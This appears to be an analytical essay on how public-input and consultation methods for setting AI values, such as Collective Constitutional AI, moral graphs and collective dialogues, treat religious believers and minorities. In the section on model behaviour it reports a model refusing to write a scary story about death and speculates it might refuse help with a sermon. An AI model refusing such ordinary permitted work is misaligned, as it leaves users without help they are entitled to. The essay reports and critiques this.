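The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that falls sharply if either group rejects a statement. They kept the highest-ranked statements, merged those that overlapped and reworded them as instructions, producing a constitution of 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

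Anthropic used the new constitution in a training method called Constitutional AI. A model writes two answers to a prompt, a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers use many such choices to train the final model. Anthropic trained a "Public" model on the new constitution and a "Standard" model on the 58 principles its own staff had compiled for Claude. The models were otherwise identical, so any systematic difference in behaviour should come from the constitutions.

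### What a religious minority could block

The group-aware consensus score for a statement *s* is

GAC(s) = ∏_{g ∈ G} P(agree | g, s)

*G* is the set of opinion groups, and P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with statement *s*. The formula multiplies these probabilities. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

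That statement would have narrowly missed the public constitution, because the effective threshold was 0.723. The researchers arrived at this number by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and going down the ranking until they had 95 from the public, not by deciding how much agreement was sufficient. With two groups, the threshold amounts to roughly 85% agreement in each.

Suppose that every member of some faith rejects a statement and everyone else agrees with it. The outcome depends on the size of the faith and on where the clustering puts its members:

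| Where the faith's members fall | Calculation | Score | Does the statement pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of each group | 0.90 × 0.90 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 15% of each group | 0.85 × 0.85 | 0.7225 | No, narrowly |
| 10% of all participants, all in Group B | 1 × 0.717 | 0.717 | No, narrowly |
| A third group of their own | 1 × 1 × 0 | 0 | No |

A faith spread evenly across both groups can therefore oppose a statement unanimously and still fail to block it until it makes up almost 15% of each group. If the same people formed an opinion group of their own, they could veto the statement however few they were. The safeguard protects the groups that the clustering finds, which need not be religious. Polis groups people by their votes on all the statements, so a faith whose members disagree with their neighbours on only two or three statements will probably not form a group of its own.

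Evangelical Protestants, who are a little under a quarter of American adults, could have blocked a statement by all voting the same way, though people who share a faith rarely do. Muslims, who are about 1%, were too few to block one. The 275 statements received an average of about 139 votes each, so perhaps one or two of the people voting on any given statement were Muslim.

The score also makes it much harder for a minority to add a principle than to block one. Even a faith with its own opinion group would need most people in the other groups to agree with its proposal. This favours statements that almost nobody disputes, which helps explain why the constitution contains bland principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities".

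### Religion in the two constitutions

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both texts, which treat religion differently.

| Subject | Standard constitution | Public constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of religion | Explicit, alongside freedom of thought and conscience | Not mentioned, only "human rights to freedom" in general |
| Treatment of believers | No discrimination based on religion | Acceptance of people of different religions and sexual orientations, in one principle |
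| The model's own beliefs | No implying that it has religious beliefs | Not mentioned |
| Non-western traditions | Avoid answers that may offend them | Not mentioned |
| Strong convictions | Not mentioned | Avoid promoting "extreme beliefs" or "harmful ideologies" |

The constitution that Anthropic's staff compiled gives traditional believers more explicit protection than the public one. The staff took its principle on religious freedom from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The closest principle in the public constitution is about human rights in general, and it repeats one of the researchers' starting statements. Participants may have cared about religious freedom without thinking of it as a matter for chatbots.

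A religious believer could welcome the instruction that a chatbot not imply it has religious beliefs, or worry about it. Many would agree that a machine has no religious faith. Others might fear that a model trained this way will avoid religion altogether, although the principle covers only the model's own beliefs and still allows it to explain what Catholics believe.

A secular pluralist would probably see the public principle on acceptance as ordinary mutual respect, which protects a Muslim and a gay man alike. Many traditional Christians and Muslims accept gay people as people but hold that homosexual acts are wrong, and they would want the model to distinguish the two. If a pastor asked for help with a sermon on traditional marriage, a grader model might rate a refusal as the more "accepting" response. It is unclear who put religion and sexual orientation in the same sentence. The paper's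 table of merged statements should show the originals, but it mistakenly prints two statements about asking users for clarification instead.

The phrase "extreme beliefs" has no definition, so one voter may have been thinking of terrorism and another of young-earth creationism. Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that a model will fill in the meaning of a vague principle from its training data. Developers may find it hard to tell in advance which views that will favour. This should trouble a secular pluralist too, because a grader model decides what counts as extreme without even a test like Gabriel's for unreasonable people.

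Participants also rejected the statement "AI should be an ordained minister". Many devout people would have voted the same way. The Catholic Church, for example, ordains only baptised men. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show a wish to keep AI out of religion, as a secular reader might think.

### How the two models behaved

The Public and Standard models were about equally capable, scoring 72.3% and 72.4% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. People who compared them found them similarly helpful but rated the Standard model slightly more harmless, a barely statistically significant difference.

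The clearest difference was on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it has too little information to answer a question. For example, a model might be asked which of two neighbours, one Jewish and one Christian, is greedy, when the story doesn't say. The Public model had a lower bias score in all nine categories, including religion. Anthropic called the overall difference "clear but small" and reported the largest improvements for disability and physical appearance.

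Low bias of this sort is worth having, but a model can have it without representing anyone's values. A model that answered every BBQ item with "there is not enough information" would get a perfect score without knowing anything about Judaism. It would not insult a Jewish user, but it might not help one who asked how Jewish law applies to a dying parent's treatment.

Another test, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of various groups of Americans. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably due to the principles on impartiality. They reported these results by political ideology, not religion, so a comparable loss for religious groups is plausible but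 unproven.

BBQ can also miss favouritism between faiths. Brigham Young University (BYU), which leads the consortium behind the Religious Representation Benchmark, reports that Grok strongly favoured Catholics and Protestants and showed negative bias towards Jehovah's Witnesses, Baha'is and Hindus.

The Public model was more forthcoming when it had scientific evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why it wasn't, while the Standard model said it had no view. Likewise, the Public model would probably contradict a young-earth creationist about the age of the universe but decline to say whether God exists. It also refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because participants had endorsed the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Few of them were likely thinking of sermons on hell, but the model might also have refused to help a preacher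 write one.

These examples are only suggestive, because the researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by training a small Llama model on Anthropic's 58 principles and having another model compare its answers with those of an untrained baseline, one principle at a time. On the principle against discrimination by race, sex, religion and other traits, the judging model preferred the trained model's answers only 35% of the time. The trained model did better on several specific prohibitions and worse on abstract, positive ideals. The model was small and its training method was simpler than Anthropic's, so the result may not carry over to Claude. If it does, a believer should put little trust in the wording of either constitution, and perhaps least in the public one, which consists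 mostly of positive ideals.

### Majority rule and models for communities

Caputo objects that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles that most participants chose would govern the model even when people who reject them use it. This is too harsh a description of the vote, since a bare majority could not pass anything. One of the divisive statements Caputo cites, which put the common good above individual rights, failed for lack of agreement between the groups. The objection is much stronger against the finished model. A Muslim who lost the vote would still have to use a model trained on the result, and so would a Muslim in Indonesia who never had a vote. The experiment did not impose its result on anyone, however, because Claude kept its Anthropic-written constitution at the time.

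Huang and colleagues acknowledge many of the study's limits. Their sample was small and entirely American. Participants voted without discussing the statements, and might have agreed on a principle while disagreeing about how to apply it. The researchers gave every principle equal weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them, which matters when acceptance of religions conflicts with acceptance of sexual orientations. They also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, citing privacy, so the study cannot show whether devout participants voted differently from everyone else.

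Caputo suggests that people might instead each set the values of the AI they use. Another answer is to let each community write its own constitution. When CIP announced the results of the experiment, it hoped that communities around the world would use such techniques to train models suited to their own cultures, and it has since built a tool to help them do this. CIP's *Community Models* describes how members propose and vote on principles through Polis, again with group-aware consensus. For each question, the AI drafts an answer, checks it against the community's constitution and revises it, without being retrained.

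CIP describes three groups that used the tool: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and people returning to society after long prison sentences. None is a religious community, though the Nigerians wanted a model that would respect their country's diverse religious norms. In their constitution, the former prisoners told the model to send users to a lawyer before a parole officer. CIP thinks an outside panel would probably not have come up with this advice. A religious community might supply similar inside knowledge, such as whom a Hasidic woman can safely ask for help with a violent husband.

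All three groups finished their constitutions, but members often made little use of the chatbots afterwards. CIP found that people could usually get what they wanted from an ordinary chatbot by asking for it. It concluded that collective rules matter more where an institution, such as a hospital using AI in triage, imposes a system on people who cannot change it. By that reasoning, a Catholic hospital network has more use for its own constitution than an individual Catholic using a chatbot does.

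### The three cases under each constitution

In the mortgage case, the public constitution works fairly well. It favours answers that acknowledge "more than one correct answer" and refer the user to other sources, so a model could report both the strict and the permissive ruling and suggest asking a scholar. Under the Standard constitution, the model must also avoid seeming to give financial advice, which might make it more hesitant. A constitution written by Muslims would not necessarily settle the matter. If the voters split into strict and permissive groups, neither ruling would pass, and they might agree only that the model should say which scholars it is following.

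The public constitution favours balanced information, facts over opinion, and not judging users, so a model trained on it would probably set out the main positions on abortion or decline to take one. The Standard constitution favours support for "life, liberty, and personal security". A Catholic could read "life" as including the unborn, while a supporter of abortion rights could rely on "liberty" in the same line. Neither constitution has a rule for choosing between these two arguments.

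The Muslim community does better under the company's Standard constitution than under the public's in the image case. Both experimental models wrote only text, but an image model trained on the Standard constitution would have a reason not to draw Muhammad, because one of its principles is to avoid offending non-western traditions. The researchers included "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives" among the starting statements for the public vote, but it did not make the final 75. A specific ban on drawing the Prophet would have needed about 85% support in both groups, nearly all of it from people who are not Muslim.

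## OpenAI's public-input grants and the consultation of religious groups

OpenAI paid ten teams to try different procedures for gathering public input, whereas Anthropic and CIP tested a single one. In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting AI's rules democratically, within the limits of the law. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. The results were "not (at least for now)" binding on OpenAI.

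The company listed eight sample questions for the teams. None mentions religion. The closest is about what principles should guide AI on topics that involve both human rights and "local cultural or legal differences", such as LGBTQ rights and women's rights, and whether a model's answers should change with the location or culture. Many believers would object to having their moral views treated as local cultural differences. A Catholic who thinks abortion is wrong, for example, thinks it is wrong everywhere.

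OpenAI judged applications partly on whether small groups could influence matters of significant concern to them. It also suggested that questions about a minority might need extra participants from that minority. A team that followed this advice in the image case would recruit a higher proportion of Muslims than there is in the population.

The grant program drew nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) reports what the ten winning teams learned. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. People recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. One team found that a small group always felt strongly that AI assistants should not refuse certain questions, and that majority voting produced results this group strongly disliked.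 Majority voting would have the same effect on a small religious group with an unusual conviction.

### Turning a religious duty into a personal value

One of the ten projects put a religious question directly to the public. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to difficult messages. Participants could choose a message about a parent with a disobedient son, one about the weapons used in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, or one that read "I am a Christian girl and am considering getting an abortion". The researchers matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and politics, but not by religion.

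Each participant first talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4. People often begin with slogans or rules, so the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It discarded anything that was only a means to an end and wrote up the rest as a "values card", with a title and a short list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card, and the software merged cards that expressed the same value.

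GPT-4 then wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with other concerns. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

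To find the winning values, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores higher if it beats other values, especially values that have themselves beaten others. Suppose participants judge "seek guidance from your church" wiser than both "obey the Bible" and "obey your pastor", and then judge "grow in your own faith" wiser than "seek guidance from your church". With PageRank's usual settings, personal growth gets about 41% of the total score and church guidance about 34%, even though church guidance beat two values and personal growth only one.

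The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also found that the graph could bring out the views of people with relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among participants who had had an abortion or considered one, rose towards the top as votes came in, while a simple count of votes would have moved it slightly down. A moral theologian might reply that having faced a decision gives a person only one kind of expertise about it.

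The paper prints one interview in full, with a Christian woman who began by saying that life is sacred to God and that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked for a personal story. She recalled thinking she was pregnant in college, when she would have had an abortion, and said her faith had since matured. The chatbot summed up her value as "Religious Adherence", meaning that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card recording this value would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone, which was misleading because the researchers intend the graph to shape a model that everyone uses. She still accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the printed card does not include that limit.

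The card therefore keeps only part of her duty, the idea that a believer's religion should guide her decisions and that ignoring it has consequences. It drops her main point, that Christianity is true and that God forbids abortion to everyone. The winner in her part of the graph at the next stage, "Faith-anchored personal growth", moved further from her view by stressing the user's own relationship with their faith and their personal conscience. Many Protestants would be comfortable with that, but a Catholic might answer that a conscience can be mistaken and that the Church has the authority to correct it.

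Klingefjord and colleagues regard this movement as a strength because it eases ideological conflict. They had a language model rate how ideological people's first replies were, and it rated hers highest among those about abortion. They instructed the model to count "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as a sign of ideology. By that standard, almost any firm religious teaching on abortion is ideological, as is the view that nobody may interfere with a woman's choice.

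A secular pluralist can defend the translation because a model that serves people of all faiths cannot act on the claim that only one is true. It can still help a Christian think as a Christian, and the woman said the card was right for that purpose. The defence would be stronger if participants had clearly chosen the change themselves, but GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the stories that presented one value as wiser than another. The researchers admit that a convincing story might sway people. They also had not yet tried the method in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or the United Arab Emirates.

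### Support among Christians, other believers and the non-religious

Another funded team did measure opinion by religion. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) produced three sets of rules for AI assistants, covering medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans.

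Participants learned about the issue online, wrote their own suggestions and voted on other people's. GPT-4 turned the most widely accepted suggestions into draft rules, which experts revised. A second group of participants commented on the draft, and about 1,000 more voted on the final version. To find suggestions that crossed social divides, the researchers scored each by its support in whichever group liked it least:

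b = min(a₁, a₂, …, a_N)

Here *a₁* to *a_N* are the rates of agreement in *N* groups. Collective Constitutional AI let an algorithm find groups from people's votes, but Konya and colleagues fixed theirs in advance by age, gender, race, party and religion. Religious people therefore counted as a group even if they disagreed with one another about most things. This table gives the percentage who supported each final policy:

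| Group | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 78 | 82 | 76 |
| Religious, not Christian | 77 | 75 | 79 |
| Non-religious | 70 | 81 | 81 |
| Everyone | 75 | 81 | 78 |

All three policies had broad support, and the non-religious were the least satisfied with the one on medical advice. But the middle row combines Muslims, Jews, Hindus and others, because the researchers wanted at least 100 people in every group. Muslims were about 1% of the sample, so all of them could have rejected a policy without visibly changing the figure. The row also has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

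The samples had too few Protestants (about 32%, against 46% of Americans) and too many people with no religion (about 40%, against 24%). Correcting for this would change overall support by only about a point, since the groups mostly agreed. A bigger problem is that participants were unusually keen on AI, and Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be as much as ten points lower.

The subjects were also ones on which religious people could agree fairly easily. Under the medical policy, an assistant should rank its sources from medical societies' guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. A Catholic and an atheist can both accept that ranking for questions about whether a vaccine works. The ranking doesn't help a Catholic who asks whether she may morally take a vaccine developed with cells from an aborted fetus.

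The team later got even higher support by asking the public only about goals. In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), members of the public voted on what an assistant should achieve in conversations about mental health, and experts wrote the rules for achieving it. Between 96% and 98% of participants supported the goals, including at least 92% of every group, religious groups among them. The researchers suggest that people who share a goal often disagree only about how to achieve it, which experts can judge better. This makes sense for mental health, but religious disputes are often about the goal itself. When they are about the means, as with the mortgage, the experts are scholars who also disagree.

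### What OpenAI did with the results

After the grants, OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August it also compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt in a series. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with people about 80% of the time. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI does not list religion among them. Its absence is weak evidence that religious people were content, because OpenAI chose the prompts and participants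 had to read English.

OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with participants. It defends this process by saying that people judged single answers without considering wider dangers, such as large-scale political manipulation. It also suggests that it might one day offer several default settings for different value systems. That would interest religious communities more than anything in the 2025 changes, since a single default cannot suit both a Catholic and a supporter of abortion rights.

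### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

In all these projects, religious people took part as individual members of the public. In 2026 Anthropic consulted people because they were religious thinkers. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, about 15 of them, all Christian, met the company in late March, and a meeting in late April included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Mormons and Greek Orthodox Christians. By May the company had talked to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*.

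Anthropic says that it is not aligning Claude with "any one tradition's worldview". It describes drawing on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor" as a principle of Claude's constitution. The current constitution is a long essay about character and judgement, whereas the 2023 experiment used a list of 58 principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) use "good values" to mean "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom, not a fixed set of correct answers. They count religion among the subjects on which reasonable people disagree and ask Claude to engage respectfully with many perspectives.

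Participants were mostly impressed. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Fauria that the staff were intellectually curious and approvingly called the meetings "pretty nerdy". The group discussed topics ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. According to an essay from the Cosmos Institute, they also considered whether Claude could in some sense be a child of God. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, found the company sincere, but he also told Scientific American that it was unclear, even to participants, what would be done with their input.

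Anthropic has reported one practical result. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so researchers gave Claude a tool for reminding itself of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, though the researchers do not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. The traditions' experience of forming character may therefore be useful to the company, but drawing on that experience is different from adopting a community's position on a disputed question such as abortion.

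### Who speaks for a faith

A random sample gives every believer equal weight, whether bishop or doubter. This affects the results because leaders and members often disagree. Pew Research Center surveys have found that around six in ten American Catholics want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, while their Church teaches that it is gravely wrong. A company that polled American Catholics would therefore hear mostly support for legal abortion, even though their bishops would tell it that abortion is gravely wrong.

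What a religion's members think and what the religion teaches are both worth knowing. A poll is the better source when a user asks what Catholics think, but a poor one when she asks what Catholicism teaches, because the Church does not settle its doctrine by survey. Islamic law likewise depends on texts and on scholars trained to interpret them, and most Muslims in a random sample could not say much about the rulings on *riba*.

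The weakness of consultation is that the company chooses whom to consult. Green received his invitation through a friend of a friend. Anthropic's account does not name the groups it met, so an Ahmadi, or a woman whose tradition ordains only men, cannot tell whether anyone like them took part. A random sample also has gaps, but outsiders can see the rule for choosing people and measure who is missing.

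The anthropologist Webb Keane has a more basic objection. He told Fauria that people conventionally think of religion as a "rule book", an idea that comes from religions of scripture, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that looks to religion for moral principles it can extract will therefore favour those traditions and distort others that are not mainly systems of ethics. The religious studies scholar Tomoko Masuzawa adds that Buddhists and Hindus did not see their traditions as clearly bounded until European scholars arrived. If so, even counting "more than 15" groups relies on a Western way of dividing up religions.

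Keane's objection is convincing against any attempt to reduce religions to a list of principles. Anthropic can fairly reply that it prefers judgement to rules, and that it asked religious thinkers how good character forms. Confucians and Buddhists have at least as much to say about that as Christians. But the company is still asking what religion can contribute to ethics, which leaves out most of religion for people who practise it mainly as worship, ritual and family obligation.

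The Cosmos Institute essay raises a different problem, which is that the model reconciles conflicting traditions internally before the user sees anything. Askell and colleagues partly answer this by asking Claude to present several perspectives on politically sensitive topics where there is no moral consensus. Claude must still choose which perspectives to include and how to describe them.

Critics also worry that consultation commits the company to nothing. Anthropic says only that it hopes the conversations "might inform" its work. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it is worth asking whether executives are sincere, and would rather judge their actions and their business incentives. Green answers that religious thinkers would quickly notice insincerity and that the backlash would hurt the company. That risk gives Anthropic a reason to listen politely, but not necessarily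 to change anything.

Pluralists have a good reason not to make such meetings binding. If 15 Christians could decide how Claude behaves, their decisions would also apply to its Hindu and atheist users. Anthropic could still publish what each group asked for and explain its decisions, which would come closer to the public justification that Gabriel calls for in his later work. OpenAI partly did this in 2025 when it released its survey data and said that it had rejected some proposals.

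### The three cases, by vote and by consultation

Consultation is the best method for the mortgage case. Jurists could tell a company which rulings exist and who accepts them, which a poll of the public could not. Claude's constitution already allows it to answer within a framework that is clear from context. In Askell and colleagues' example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. It can likewise explain the strict and permissive rulings without taking a position on whether Islam is true. The moral graph is less suitable, because a winning value such as personal growth in faith might lead a model to ask the user about his conscience when he wanted to know the law.

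In the abortion case, the user has not mentioned a religion, unlike the girl in Klingefjord and colleagues' scenario. A model that followed "Informed Autonomy" would help her make her own decision, which an opponent of abortion would see as taking a side. Claude's constitution favours giving balanced information and not volunteering opinions. It also lets businesses that build on Claude change some of these defaults, so a Catholic charity could probably have Claude explain the Church's teaching without giving equal space to the alternatives.

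The result of a vote on images of Muhammad depends on how the organisers define the groups. Suppose 15% of Muslims and 70% of everyone else accept a rule allowing the model to draw him. Under Konya and colleagues' formula, the rule scores 15% if Muslims are a group of their own. If they are a tenth of a larger "religious, not Christian" group, roughly as in the actual samples, that group's support is 64.5% and the Muslim objection has little effect. As in Collective Constitutional AI, a ban would also need wide support from people who are not Muslim.

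In a meeting, Muslim scholars could at least explain the objection in their own terms, including why some Shia Muslims do not share it. But a ban for all users would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal to align Claude with one tradition. The constitution's absolute prohibitions cover things like weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material, and none protects what a religion holds sacred.
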